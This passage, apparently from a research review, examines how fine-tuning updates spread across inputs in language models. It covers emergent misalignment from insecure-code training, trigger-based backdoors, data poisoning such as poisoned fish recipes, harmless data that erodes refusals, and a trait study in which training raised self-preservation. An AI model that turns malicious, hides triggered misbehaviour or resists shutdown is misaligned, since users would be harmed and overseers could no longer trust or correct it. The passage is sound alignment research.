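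The table shows only the effect of the push against a rejected token. If B were the preferred token at the same position, an equal push in its favour would more than offset that effect, and B would rise from 10% to about 23%. But in full responses the wording soon diverges, and the model then predicts the words of the two responses in different contexts. The push against the rejected response therefore squeezes probabilities in that response's own contexts, and its effect reaches the preferred response through the kernel.

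To find where the missing probability went, Ren and Sutherland identified the model's most likely token at each position in the preferred response. The log-probability of these tokens rose from −113 to −63 within eight passes through the data, so probability was moving to tokens that were already the most likely. Longer supervised fine-tuning beforehand, which makes a model more confident, also made the probabilities of other responses fall faster.

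They then tried to weaken the effect by training on both the preferred and the rejected responses before DPO, so that the rejected ones would start out more likely. The probabilities of other responses then fell more slowly. Before DPO, the model trained this way won 47% of comparisons against the standard model, with either ChatGPT or Claude as the judge. After four passes of DPO, it won 69% with ChatGPT and 60% with Claude.

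Later work identifies the same main cause. Ren adds that the effect grows during DPO because the rejected responses become less and less likely. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) also finds the effect in models that process both images and text, where it comes from rejected answers that are too easy to dismiss. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes it to errors that grow quickly in directions where the loss curves sharply.

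Because of squeezing, trying to train exploits away by penalising one bad response does not necessarily move probability to good ones. If the model's most likely response is also an exploit, the penalty can make it even more likely. But squeezing among responses to a single prompt would also happen in a lookup table with a softmax, so it is not by itself evidence that inputs are coupled.

### New facts that leak into other prompts

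Sun, Aksitov and colleagues measured coupling between prompts directly by teaching models one text at a time (*How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, 2025). They had Gemini 1.5 Pro write 1,320 short texts, 110 for each of 12 keywords naming colours, places, jobs and foods. The texts ranged from plain facts to fantastical stories and shuffled words. In each run, one text took one of the eight places in each of 20 to 40 consecutive training batches, and ordinary data filled the rest. They repeated the experiment with versions of PaLM 2, Gemma and Llama.

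One text claimed that people most often associate joy with the colour vermilion. After training on it, a model also used "vermilion" for the colour of sand, polluted water and human skin. To measure this leakage, Sun and colleagues took a set of unrelated prompts on the same theme (here, colours) and averaged the ratio

$$\frac{p_{\text{after}}(\text{keyword}\mid\text{prompt})}{p_{\text{before}}(\text{keyword}\mid\text{prompt})}$$

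Leakage into prompts on other themes, such as countries or jobs, was much weaker but still present.

Of eight measurements taken before training, the best predictor of leakage was the probability the model assigned to the keyword at its position in the text. Texts leaked when this probability was below about 1 in 1,000 and leaked very little when it was higher. The threshold held across model families and sizes. The relationship is unlikely to be an artefact of measuring leakage as a ratio, since the 110 texts for a keyword shared the same test prompts and therefore the same starting probabilities. It was already visible after the model had seen a text three times, at intervals of 20 batches.

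The one-step formula explains only part of this. The error at the keyword is 1 minus its probability, so a surprising word produces a larger update than an expected one. But the first step is almost the same size for a word with a probability of 1 in 1,000 as for one with 1 in 100,000, because the errors are 0.999 and 0.99999. The rarer word's probability has further to rise, so perhaps leakage accumulates while the model learns the text. Leakage and memorisation grew together over the first five steps in PaLM 2 but not in Gemma or Llama, and Sun and colleagues say they do not know the mechanism.

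They did find evidence that the surprise itself contributes. They took the 48 texts that leaked most and had Gemini rewrite them so that related words led up to the keyword. For example, a text claiming that ripe bananas are vermilion described a bright red-orange colour before naming it. The rewrites made the keyword less surprising and cut the median leakage by 75% in PaLM 2 and by about 50% in Gemma and Llama, while the models still learned the original texts. Rewriting changes more than one word's probability, but simply rewording the texts or adding the claim's logical consequences reduced leakage less.

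A second remedy bears more directly on whether isolated changes are possible. After training, Sun and colleagues undid the largest 8% of the weight changes. The median leakage fell by 96% in PaLM 2, about 70% in Gemma and about 50% in Llama, and memorisation stayed largely intact. Gradient descent had therefore reached weights close to others that held the new text with much less leakage. In PaLM 2, most of the leakage was avoidable even though different inputs share weights.

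Sun and colleagues also put the texts in the prompt and left the weights fixed. The relationship between surprise and leakage was much weaker than after training, though still visible for some keywords. A text in the prompt also stops having any effect once it is removed, whereas leakage from training persists in every later conversation.

### Spillover between traits

Leakage also affects behaviour that is harder to pin to a single word. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, studied 24 traits, including power-seeking, cooperation, sycophancy and claiming to be sentient. They tried to strengthen one trait at a time in Qwen3.5-9B, its base version (before training as an assistant) and Nemotron-3-Super-120B, and then measured all 24. They used four methods, though not every method on every model:

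- a system prompt that described the trait
- eight example answers in the prompt
- supervised fine-tuning on 50 example answers
- reinforcement learning with the trait's score as the reward

Another language model scored the answers, and Hunter and colleagues expressed the changes in standard deviations. They left out runs that failed to strengthen the intended trait.

In the median of 237 successful runs, the average absolute change in the other traits was 0.27 times the change in the target trait. Larger intended changes usually brought larger side effects. The ratio is probably somewhat inflated, because averaging absolute sizes counts random noise as change and each run used only one random seed.

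The ratio was similar for all four methods, two of which do not change the weights, so it is limited evidence about weight updates. A prompt for narcissism may also produce power-seeking because the model associates the two traits, and fine-tuning may draw on the same association. Some traits also overlap by definition, and no example answer expresses just one. Hunter and colleagues filtered out questions that mixed traits but acknowledge that they cannot cleanly separate the effects of training from properties of the data.

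They then asked what predicts the side effects of supervised fine-tuning. The table gives rank correlations with the measured spillover, where 1 would mean that a method put all the changes in the right order:

| Prediction based on | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The same fine-tuning on the other models | 0.71 |
| Average effect of training the same model on other traits | 0.58 |
| System prompts on the same model | 0.58 |
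| Reinforcement learning on the same model | 0.42 |
| Forecasts by Claude Opus 5.5 | about 0.35 |
| Fine-tuning on neutral data | 0.34 |
| Correlations between traits in people | 0.32 |
| Spillover in the opposite direction | 0.18 |

The agreement of 0.71 between models suggests that coupling between traits is not specific to one model's weights. However, the models trained on the same example answers, which could explain part of the agreement. Another part could come from changes that occur whatever the target trait is, which Hunter and colleagues call drift. In Qwen3.5-9B, training on other traits lowered the model's measured care for the user by an average of 0.99 and raised its claims of sentience by 0.72. It also made the model more likely to comply with harmful requests.

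Fine-tuning on answers that were not meant to express any trait helps separate drift from the effect of a target. In Qwen3.5-9B, this fine-tuning shifted traits about half as much as typical spillover. The drift had a correlation of 0.88 with the difference between the model and its base version, so almost any fine-tuning may undo some of the training that turned the base model into an assistant.

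Training on a trait sometimes had effects that seemed contrary to it. Training on cooperation increased compliance with harmful requests by 0.84 and punitiveness by 0.62, and it made the models less agreeable. Training a model to claim sentience raised self-preservation by 1.10. The training data was meant to be harmless, unlike in emergent misalignment, where narrow training on bad behaviour spreads widely.

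### Why spillover can be lopsided

Hunter and colleagues found that training on trait A can change trait B much more than training on B changes A, even though the tangent kernel is symmetric. The correlation between spillover and a prediction based on the opposite direction was only 0.18 for supervised fine-tuning and 0.56 for reinforcement learning. Training on spitefulness raised power-seeking by 0.43, while the reverse effect was only 0.12. Training on honesty and humility lowered narcissism by 0.59, but training on narcissism left honesty and humility almost unchanged.

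This is consistent with the one-step formula, which predicts equal effects only for equal-sized steps. A training run usually continues until its target has moved far enough, and some targets need larger steps than others. Suppose the kernel is symmetric and constant, with values of 20 for A with itself, 5 for B with itself and 4 between them. Raising A by 1 then moves B by $4/20 = 0.2$, while raising B by 1 moves A by $4/5 = 0.8$, four times as much.

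A fixed kernel of this simple kind cannot give the two effects opposite signs, but drift can. Suppose the kernel makes training on either A or B raise the other by 0.2, and drift from any fine-tuning also raises A by 0.7 and lowers B by 0.5. Training on A then lowers B by 0.3, and training on B raises A by 0.9.

A further cause may explain why reinforcement learning was more symmetric. Supervised fine-tuning increases the probability of particular written answers, while the evaluation scores new answers from the model. If $\ell_A$ is the fine-tuning loss for A and $J_B$ is the average score on B, a small step on A changes $J_B$ by

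$$-\eta\,\langle \nabla_w J_B,\,\nabla_w \ell_A\rangle$$

The effect in the opposite direction is $-\eta\,\langle \nabla_w J_A,\,\nabla_w \ell_B\rangle$. It involves a different pair of gradients, so the two effects need not match even after one step. Reinforcement learning instead raises the score itself, so its effect in both directions is approximately $\eta\,\langle \nabla_w J_B,\,\nabla_w J_A\rangle$. The match is only approximate because training and evaluation use different questions, the scores are rescaled, and the kernel can change during a run. The measurements fit this explanation but do not test it against the others.

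For exploits, symmetry is therefore useful for reasoning about a single step but unreliable over a run, so each direction needs its own experiment. Even if training a model into an exploit does little damage elsewhere, ordinary training might still do a lot to remove the exploit. Likewise, Hunter and colleagues warn that training a model to have a concerning trait does not reliably reveal which harmless traits would increase it.

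### When updates fail to spread

The effects of fine-tuning can also spread too little. A model trained on "Evan Armstrong is the first person to visit Mars" should be able to complete "The first person to walk on Mars is", but models often fail at this. Lukas Berglund and colleagues named this problem the reversal curse. A likely reason is that the training sentence teaches the model to predict the description after the name, but not the name after the description. A gradient step on one sentence may therefore hardly affect the other, even though they mean almost the same thing.

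In *Can Gradient Descent Simulate Prompting?*, Zhang, Choshen and Andreas (2025) compared learning from a prompt with learning from a weight update. They first familiarised Llama 3.2 1B with the format of each task. On SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages, the model answered 87.7% correctly with the passage in the prompt. When they removed the passage and instead took one gradient step on it, accuracy was 47.3%. On a task of continuing Wikipedia text, the figures were 43.0% and 29.1%.

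They then tried to make gradient steps work more like prompts through meta-training, which adjusts the starting weights so that a later update has a desired effect. It has two nested loops:

1. In the inner loop, the model takes one gradient step on a passage.
2. In the outer loop, training compares the updated model's answers with those of the original model when it has the passage in its prompt, and changes the starting weights to reduce the difference.

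Using the correct answers as the target gave almost the same results. The first-order effect of a training step on a passage depends on the inner product of the passage's and the answer's weight gradients, so meta-training can work by increasing this inner product (the kernel) for answers that follow from the passage.

Meta-training with correct answers as the target raised accuracy after one gradient step from 47.3% to 58.6% on SQuAD and from 29.1% to 37.2% on Wikipedia text. Restricting the updates to a small, simple set of weight changes raised the SQuAD figure to 72.0%, still well below the accuracy from prompting. On newly generated examples of the reversal curse, accuracy improved substantially but stayed lower than when the training sentence had the description first. Most of the improvement on SQuAD required the gradient step on the passage, so better guessing alone does not explain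 it.

The extra spread was narrow. Meta-training on Wikipedia text raised accuracy on SQuAD only from 47.3% to about 48%. Updates on several passages also interfered with one another. A model meta-trained on single passages scored 57.2% after an update on one passage but 39.6% after updates on 16, which was below the 42.6% of the model without meta-training. Zhang and colleagues found that meta-training worked about as well when it could change each weight matrix only by a matrix of rank one (the product of a column and a row) as when it could change all the weights freely. A small change to the starting weights can therefore considerably alter how far an update spreads, even when the architecture stays the same.

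Coupling in language models follows the similarity of gradients, which only partly matches similarity of meaning. Training on a claim about joy can change a model's answer about sand, because both prompts ask for a colour in a similar way, while training on a fact may not teach the model its reversal. Conversely, Chang, Mucsányi and Oh found strongly aligned gradients for facts and their negations. This makes it harder to say whether an exploit is isolated. Training good behaviour on prompts that a person considers similar to the exploit's may offer little protection if their gradients are nearly perpendicular to the exploit's. Training on prompts that look unrelated can suppress or strengthen the exploit if their gradients align with its gradient.

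## Can fine-tuning keep bad behaviour narrow?

The best-known case of training on one kind of prompt changing a model's answers to very different prompts comes from 2025. Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, then the model behind most versions of ChatGPT, on 6,000 requests for simple programs. Each request was paired with an answer that contained a security hole and didn't mention it. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code, but it also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) describes answers proposing that AIs enslave humans and suggesting that a user fed up with their husband bake him muffins laced with antifreeze. Betley and colleagues named the effect emergent misalignment, where "misaligned" means malicious, deceptive or dangerous to the user.

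After the fine-tuning, 20% of GPT-4o's answers to eight selected questions were misaligned, as were 5.9% of its answers to a larger set. It almost never gave such answers before. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that Betley and colleagues picked the eight questions after seeing the results, so the 5.9% figure is the better guide to how common the behaviour was.

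Control models help narrow down the cause. The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler* reports that a model fine-tuned on secure answers to the same requests showed no misalignment. Neither did a model trained on the same insecure code when the requests were changed to ask for it for educational purposes. Variety in the data also mattered, since training on 500 different examples produced little misalignment. Betley and colleagues also compared the insecure-code model with one fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests. Co-author Owain Evans said in a talk that the insecure-code model mostly refused such requests, so the training had not simply removed its safeguards. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Evans also reported the effect in base models, which have had no safety training.

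In another variant, the training data contained insecure code only when a trigger phrase appeared in the request. The model gave misaligned answers when the trigger was present and behaved normally otherwise. Fine-tuning can therefore confine the broad misbehaviour to certain inputs if the data include examples of bad behaviour on those inputs and normal behaviour on others.

Evans explains the case without a trigger in a similar way. A malicious assistant is more likely to write insecure code than a well-meaning one, so each update makes the assistant slightly more malicious. An assistant that was malicious only on coding requests would fit the data just as well, but no training example counteracts the more general change. As in catastrophic forgetting, the side effects occur on inputs outside the objective, so training doesn't penalize them. Emergent misalignment is therefore evidence that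 updates spread, but it is little evidence about whether penalizing the side effects would stop an exploit.

### How robust the effect is

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open models with 4 to 671 billion weights. They counted a model as affected only if training on insecure code made it significantly worse than training on secure code. GPT-4o was affected. Only two of the open models were affected with both random seeds tried, and each of those two had more than 200 billion weights.

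Other training data produce the effect in far smaller models. Soligo, Turner and colleagues (*Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, 2025) trained models with 0.5 to 32 billion weights on data such as bad medical advice, and every model they tested became misaligned. The size threshold that Schreiber and Goldstein found therefore seems to apply to insecure code, not to narrow fine-tuning in general.

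The measurements are also somewhat fragile. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), the measured rate shifts substantially when different judges score the same answers, and the usual score does not separate misalignment from a general loss of ability. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that a few good examples seemed to correct misaligned models almost at once, but largely because of differences in response length. After the lengths were evened out, the models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery. Small differences between rates therefore deserve little weight, though these problems do not make the spread itself an illusion.

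### Forcing a narrow solution

Soligo and colleagues tested whether a model could learn the bad behaviour without it spreading to other topics. They started from a model trained on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice. That model gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general questions.

The first attempt was to dilute the bad medical advice with good advice on other subjects. When one sixth of the data was bad medical advice, the model still became broadly misaligned. Removing the general misalignment took about twelve good examples for each bad one, but at that ratio the model gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time.

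A KL penalty worked better. They had GPT-4o turn each medical example into a parallel one in another field, such as finance, with a correct and an incorrect answer. The training objective then had two parts:

$$L(w) = L_{\text{medical}}(w) + \lambda\, D(w)$$

$L_{\text{medical}}$ is the usual loss on the bad medical advice, $D$ is the average KL divergence from the original chat model on the examples from other fields, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The best models trained this way gave bad advice on up to 65% of medical questions and gave no misaligned answers to the general evaluation questions.

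The penalty had to be strong to prevent general misalignment. With a weaker penalty, some models also seemed to have none, but it appeared when Soligo and colleagues scaled up the weight changes from fine-tuning. These models had learned the general behaviour too weakly for the tests to detect. With a stronger penalty, scaling up the weight changes did not produce general misalignment.

This result is a problem for the coupling argument. Updates on medical questions spread to other subjects, but penalising the spread in the training objective prevented it without reducing the bad medical advice. "Narrow" here means confined to a whole subject with thousands of possible questions, which is far broader than an isolated exploit. Soligo and colleagues came closer to an isolated exploit by training repeatedly on a handful of examples. With about 4 different examples for their smallest adapter,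 or 15 to 25 for a larger one, the misbehaviour stayed narrow without any penalty. However, these models gave bad medical advice much less often, and some gave all their misaligned answers in Mandarin.

### Efficiency and stability

Soligo and colleagues studied why ordinary fine-tuning ends up at the general solution when a narrow one exists. They compared the two solutions in three setups, each of which changed only the 24th of the model's 48 layers. The simplest trained a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers added to the layer's internal activations. The other two trained LoRA adapters, one of rank 1 and one of rank 32, which leave the original weights frozen and add the product of two thin matrices to them.

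They called a solution efficient if it reached a low training loss with small parameters. To measure efficiency, they multiplied the learned parameters $\theta$ by a range of factors $c$ and plotted the loss on the medical data at $c\theta$ against the length of $c\theta$. The narrow solutions usually needed a greater length to reach their lowest loss, and that loss was still higher than the general solution's.

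To measure stability, they mixed in noise:

$$\theta' = \sqrt{1-\varepsilon^2}\;\theta + \varepsilon\,\phi$$

where $\phi$ is random and perpendicular to $\theta$. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, for example, the mixture keeps 99.5% of the original parameters. At every noise level, the training loss rose more for the narrow solution than for the general one, in all three setups.

They also continued training from the narrow solution without the penalty. Both the steering vector and the adapters moved back to the general solution, and the models became broadly misaligned. Training a generally misaligned model with the penalty eventually made its misalignment narrow.

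Another comparison used ordinary text similar to pretraining data. For parameters of the same length, the general solution changed the model's predictions on this text more than the narrow one did. The ICLR 2026 version of *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* also concludes that the general solution has a lower loss, withstands noise better and affects predictions on pretraining text more.

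Part of the efficiency result would hold for almost any penalty. Training without a penalty looks for the lowest medical loss among all solutions, while the penalty rules some of them out. If both searches succeed, the penalised solution cannot have a lower medical loss than the unpenalised one at the same length. The informative finding is that the best unrestricted solution is a general one. Training returned to that solution because the narrow one had not fitted the medical data as well as possible. The loss therefore still had a gradient there, and following it led to general misalignment. If the narrow solution had fitted the data perfectly, the gradient would have been zero and training would have stayed there.

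It is less obvious why general malice should fit *medical* data better. One possibility is that a narrow model has to recognise medical questions and sometimes fails. Suppose the general model always gives the bad answer a probability of 0.5, while the narrow model gives it 0.6 on 95% of questions but only 0.001 on the 5% it misclassifies. The narrow model's average loss is 0.83, against 0.69 for the general model, because the negative logarithm of 0.001 is so large. However, language models are very good at recognising medical questions, which counts against this explanation. Another possibility is that a general disposition to harm imitates the instruction behind the data more closely than one limited to medical questions. GPT-4o wrote the bad advice under a short instruction to be subtly harmful.

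### How efficiency relates to isolation cost

Efficiency resembles the isolation cost, which is the squared size of the smallest weight change that moves one output and leaves chosen others fixed. Although the two quantities differ in important ways, both measure the difficulty of a narrow change by how far the weights must move, and in both cases narrow changes required moving them further.

Soligo and colleagues measured only the solutions that training found in one layer, so a shorter narrow solution may exist. The isolation cost also measures how far the weights must move to produce an output change of a fixed size, whereas efficiency measures the loss after the weights move a fixed distance. The formula for the isolation cost assumes a constant tangent kernel, but a LoRA adapter multiplies two learned matrices, so its effect isn't linear in its parameters even if the rest of the network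 behaves linearly.

One could directly measure how much extra weight change is needed to keep the behaviour narrow. This would mean computing the kernel between medical and general questions at the original weights, using it to predict the smallest weight change that keeps the behaviour narrow, and comparing that prediction with the change found by training. Soligo and colleagues did not do this. In a presentation of the work, they acknowledge that their measures lack a strong theoretical basis and that they have not tested whether the measures predict how models will generalise.

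### Other training paths

Training might reach the general solution or a different one depending on details such as the learning rate. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tested this by training a 32-billion-weight Qwen model on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules, which lowered the rate smoothly, restarted it, or raised and lowered it in cycles. They then looked for a run that had both a lower training loss and better general behaviour than another. The largest such advantage was small, and it shrank as they evaluated more answers.

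In most of the experiments with various models and datasets, general misalignment increased as the training loss fell. So changing the schedule does not seem to separate the narrow behaviour from general misalignment, at least for this model and dataset. However, every schedule minimised the same objective, and none of them favoured a narrow solution.

Stopping training early may help more. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of their models throughout training on insecure code. In one run of the 671-billion-weight DeepSeek-V3.1, the copy saved after 8 of 40 steps had learned 93% of the coding behaviour and showed no significant general misalignment. Across the seven runs that eventually became misaligned, the last copy without significant misalignment had learned 93% of the behaviour on average, and 75% in the lowest case.

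A constant kernel would not obviously produce this delay. In a linear model, an update on code moves the other outputs by a fixed fraction of its effect on code, so the two effects should rise together. But the delay may be partly because small changes are hard to detect. If the probability of a malicious answer rises a hundredfold, from 0.001% to 0.1%, such answers will still hardly ever appear in a few hundred samples. Evans's team tracked probabilities directly and saw a gap between the insecure-code and secure-code models very early in training.

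### Defences during training

Several defences change the training objective or the data to discourage bad behaviour from spreading. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, compared four defences on models fine-tuned on insecure code or on bad legal, medical or security advice. Two had little or inconsistent effect on general misalignment. One of these kept the model's internal activations close to their original values, and the other adjusted the weight changes after training towards a direction associated with safe behaviour.

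The two methods that worked well were a KL penalty and mixing in ordinary, harmless instructions equal to 5% of the data. Each cell in the table gives the percentage of misaligned answers to general questions, then the percentage on held-out questions from the training subject. The model is a 32-billion-weight Qwen2.5.

| Training data | No defence | KL penalty | Ordinary data mixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
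| Insecure code | 4.2 / 56.7 | 0.0 / 23.2 | 0.0 / 60.7 |
| Legal advice | 40.8 / 31.3 | 5.8 / 7.7 | 3.8 / 29.7 |
| Medical advice | 35.4 / 64.3 | 2.5 / 37.7 | 7.1 / 60.0 |
| Security advice | 40.8 / 25.3 | 2.9 / 6.3 | 3.8 / 23.0 |

Unlike Soligo and colleagues, Kaczér and colleagues computed the KL penalty on the harmful training examples themselves. The penalty therefore worked against the narrow behaviour as well as its spread, which probably explains why the second numbers fell so much. It also blocked some harmless learning. On arithmetic with the operators' meanings swapped, models trained normally got 30% to 38% of answers right, while models trained with the penalty got at most 1%.

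Mixing in ordinary data kept the narrow behaviour almost intact, though it sometimes made the models' general answers less coherent. In a later version of the study, presented at ICML 2026, the best overall results came from choosing the added examples by how differently an aligned and a misaligned model predict them. This fits the coupling argument fairly well, since the examples on which the two models differ most are presumably those where the spread would do the most damage.

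The success of a 5% mixture seems to conflict with the failure of dilution in Soligo and colleagues' experiments. Differences in the added data, models and evaluation questions may explain this. The mixture may also hide some of the misalignment. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and helpful chat. Even with 90% insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of the model's answers to the standard questions were misaligned. When they asked for the answers formatted as a Python string, the rate was 25.0%. With 20% insecure code, the rate in that format was still 22.3%.

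In a second experiment, only the recipes for fish dishes contained poison, and these made up 20% of the training data. The fine-tuned model gave no misaligned answers to a user bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip. The bad behaviour was narrower than general malice but much broader than poisoned recipes, and it depended on features of the training prompts that most evaluations would not test. The insecure-code model trained on educational requests had seemed harmless, but it also misbehaved when evaluation prompts contained cues similar to those in its training prompts.

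### Whether gradients explain the spread

If coupling causes emergent misalignment, updates on insecure code should raise the probability of malicious answers more than updates on secure code do. To first order, the size of each effect depends on inner products of weight gradients, which researchers can compute. In *Follow the Gradient* (October 2026), Reddy, Abbas and colleagues made this comparison for two models fine-tuned on Betley and colleagues' data, a 32-billion-weight Qwen model and a 24-billion-weight Mistral model.

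They collected malicious answers from each fine-tuned model and computed a compressed gradient for each answer, using only the last four transformer blocks. They did the same for 6,000 insecure and 6,000 secure code examples, then scored each example by the average similarity of its gradient to those of the malicious answers. They summarised the scores as an AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen insecure example scores higher than a randomly chosen secure one, where 0.5 is chance.

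| Model that supplied the gradients | AUC before fine-tuning | AUC after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.552 | 0.604 |
| Mistral | 0.431 | 0.865 |

The impressive 0.865 was measured on a model that was already misaligned. Explaining the spread requires the gradients from before it happened. At that point, Qwen's gradients were only slightly better than chance, and Mistral's pointed the wrong way. Reddy and colleagues conclude that the relationship emerges only after the model has become misaligned.

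A weak signal could still matter, because training adds up thousands of updates. If the scores follow normal distributions with equal variance, an AUC of 0.552 means the average insecure example scored 0.18 standard deviations above the average secure one. This difference is hard to see in single examples but easily large enough to accumulate over 6,000. The same reasoning makes the Mistral result harder to explain, because its average insecure example scored 0.25 standard deviations *below* its average secure one. To first order, training on secure code should have done more to produce malicious answers.

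The comparison omits the middle layers, where Soligo and colleagues found misalignment to be most pronounced. It also covers only the start and end of fine-tuning, so a strong link could have formed after a few steps and driven the rest of the training. The signal seems to depend on the model. The fine-tuned Mistral model also gave a high AUC, 0.832, for malicious answers written by Qwen, but the fine-tuned Qwen model gave 0.247 for Mistral's, far below chance. The study shows that misaligned models have a detectable gradient link to their training data, but gives little reason to think that the link caused the misalignment.

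### Harmless data that erodes safety

For a different kind of damage, gradients computed in advance do predict what training will do. Fine-tuning on harmless instructions can make a model more willing to comply with harmful requests. He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, looked for the examples responsible. They gave each harmless example $z$ the score

$$\langle g(z),\, g_{\text{harm}}\rangle - \langle g(z),\, g_{\text{safe}}\rangle$$

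where $g(z)$ is the example's gradient, $g_{\text{harm}}$ is the average gradient of harmful requests with compliant answers, and $g_{\text{safe}}$ is the average for the same requests with refusals. To first order, a high score means that training on $z$ favours compliance over refusal.

They then fine-tuned a model on the 100 highest-scoring examples. Reddy and colleagues report that attacks on that model succeeded more than 70% of the time, compared with 13% after fine-tuning on 100 random examples. The selected examples contained nothing harmful and were disproportionately lists, bullet points and mathematics questions.

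Reddy and colleagues computed gradients for the 939,343 examples in Tulu 3, a public fine-tuning dataset, and removed the 20% whose gradients were most similar to those of unsafe answers. They then trained small models on the rest and tested them with an attack that appends optimised tokens to harmful requests. The attack's success rate fell from 47.7% to 37% for a Qwen model, from 38% to 30% for a Llama model and from 48% to 41% for an Olmo model. Removing the 20% that a language model judged least safe had almost no effect. Removing 40% by gradient, however, brought the Llama model's rate back up to 39%.

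These experiments are stronger evidence for coupling than the insecure-code comparison, because the researchers chose the data by its gradients before training and then saw the predicted effect. But they tested whether models comply with harmful requests, which is different from the malice that Betley and colleagues found in a model that mostly refused such requests. He, Xia and Henderson also used only the first ten tokens of each answer, so their method may mainly select examples whose answers open like compliant ones.

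### A persona already in the model

According to a rival account, the model learned during pretraining to imitate many kinds of character, including malicious ones, and narrow fine-tuning selects one of them. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for such characters inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activations into features, many of which people can interpret. They picked the 1,000 features, out of 2.1 million, whose activity rose most in misaligned models, and then artificially strengthened each one in the original model.

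Wang and colleagues named one prominent feature the "toxic persona". In pretraining text, it was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made misaligned models behave better. The change in its activity also separated all the misaligned models they examined from the aligned ones. Several other influential features related to sarcasm and satire.

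Wang and colleagues also produced misalignment with reinforcement learning, using a grader that rewarded bad advice. A reward is a single number and carries much less information than 6,000 written answers, so they suggest that general misalignment is easy to specify because the model already represents it. The phrase "bad boy persona" appeared in the reasoning of some models trained this way. Fine-tuning a misaligned GPT-4o on just 120 examples of secure code removed nearly all of its general misalignment, and the same number of examples of correct health advice worked almost as well.

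Soligo and colleagues found compatible evidence in other models. The activation directions associated with misalignment had cosine similarities above 0.8 across models trained on different bad data, and removing one such direction also realigned models trained on other datasets.

The persona account also competes with the view, defended in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (Giordani, 2025), that fine-tuning merely wears away safety training. Wang and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning produced about as much misalignment in a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training as in the safety-trained version. This is difficult to explain if losing that training is the main cause.

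### How a persona would look in the gradients

A persona and gradient coupling need not exclude each other. Suppose a model mixes a malicious persona, with weight $\sigma$, and a well-meaning one:

$$p(y\mid x) = \sigma\,p_{\text{bad}}(y\mid x) + (1-\sigma)\,p_{\text{good}}(y\mid x)$$

Let a single adjustable number $s$ control the mixture through $\sigma = 1/(1+e^{-s})$. Differentiating gives

$$\frac{\partial \log p(y\mid x)}{\partial s} = r - \sigma, \qquad r = \frac{\sigma\,p_{\text{bad}}(y\mid x)}{p(y\mid x)}$$

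Here $r$ is the probability that the malicious persona produced the answer, given what the answer is. Training on an answer therefore strengthens the malicious persona to the extent that the answer is evidence for it. The contribution of $s$ to the coupling between two answers is the product of their derivatives with respect to $s$.

Suppose insecure code is 10 times as likely from the malicious persona, and a call to enslave humans is a million times as likely. If $\sigma$ starts at 0.1%, the derivatives are about 0.009 and 1, so $s$ contributes 0.009 to the coupling. When $\sigma$ reaches 20%, the derivatives are 0.51 and 0.80, so $s$ contributes 0.41, about 46 times as much. Contributions from other weights could easily hide the first value but not the second. This toy model would produce the pattern in Reddy and colleagues' results, with little visible gradient similarity before fine-tuning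 and much more afterwards, even though coupling through $s$ caused the spread from the first step. It also reproduces the educational control, because the derivative for insecure code is zero if both personas are equally likely to write it when a student asks.

In this model, selecting a persona is gradient coupling through a single shared number. Researchers still disagree about whether bad behaviour spreads in real models through a few features formed in pretraining or through many small overlaps between gradients.

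Measuring gradients at short intervals during fine-tuning would help to decide between the two accounts. If gradient overlap drives the spread, gradient similarity at each stage should predict which general questions the model will answer badly next, before the toxic-persona feature becomes more active. Some of the spread seems predictable in advance. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues used a model's internal activations on the evaluation prompts before fine-tuning to predict how well it would behave on each prompt afterwards, and explained 20% to 50% of the variation. This result fits both accounts, since a prompt might resemble the training data or might lead the model to answer as a malicious character.

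Wang and colleagues weakened the toxic-persona feature in a model that had already been trained. Their result shows that the misbehaviour depends on the feature, but not that training had to strengthen the feature to produce the misbehaviour. Blocking the persona during training would be a more decisive test. Researchers could remove the toxic-persona direction from every update in one run and keep only that direction in another. If the bad behaviour spreads through the persona, the first model should learn to write insecure code and little else, while the second should become broadly malicious.

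The educational data allow an easier test, because the code is identical and only the requests differ. If the two datasets rank the same by gradients computed before fine-tuning, but only one produces misalignment on ordinary prompts, then first-order coupling does not explain the difference. The fish recipes are a problem for the simplest persona account, because a single malicious character should not depend on whether the user is going fishing. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that models learn conditional personas, which appear only with certain cues. A different persona for each set of cues would fit their results, but it would bring the account much closer to one in which the spread of bad behaviour depends on how similarly the network processes two inputs.

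## Changes that stay confined to a few inputs

The poisoned fish recipes and the triggered insecure code both tied bad behaviour to a cue in the prompt, but each cue applied to a great many prompts. Weight changes can have much narrower effects, down to an unusual output on a single input. Ordinary training produces some of these narrow changes, and others appear only when somebody plants examples in the training data. The narrowest come from editing the weights directly.

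### Random labels

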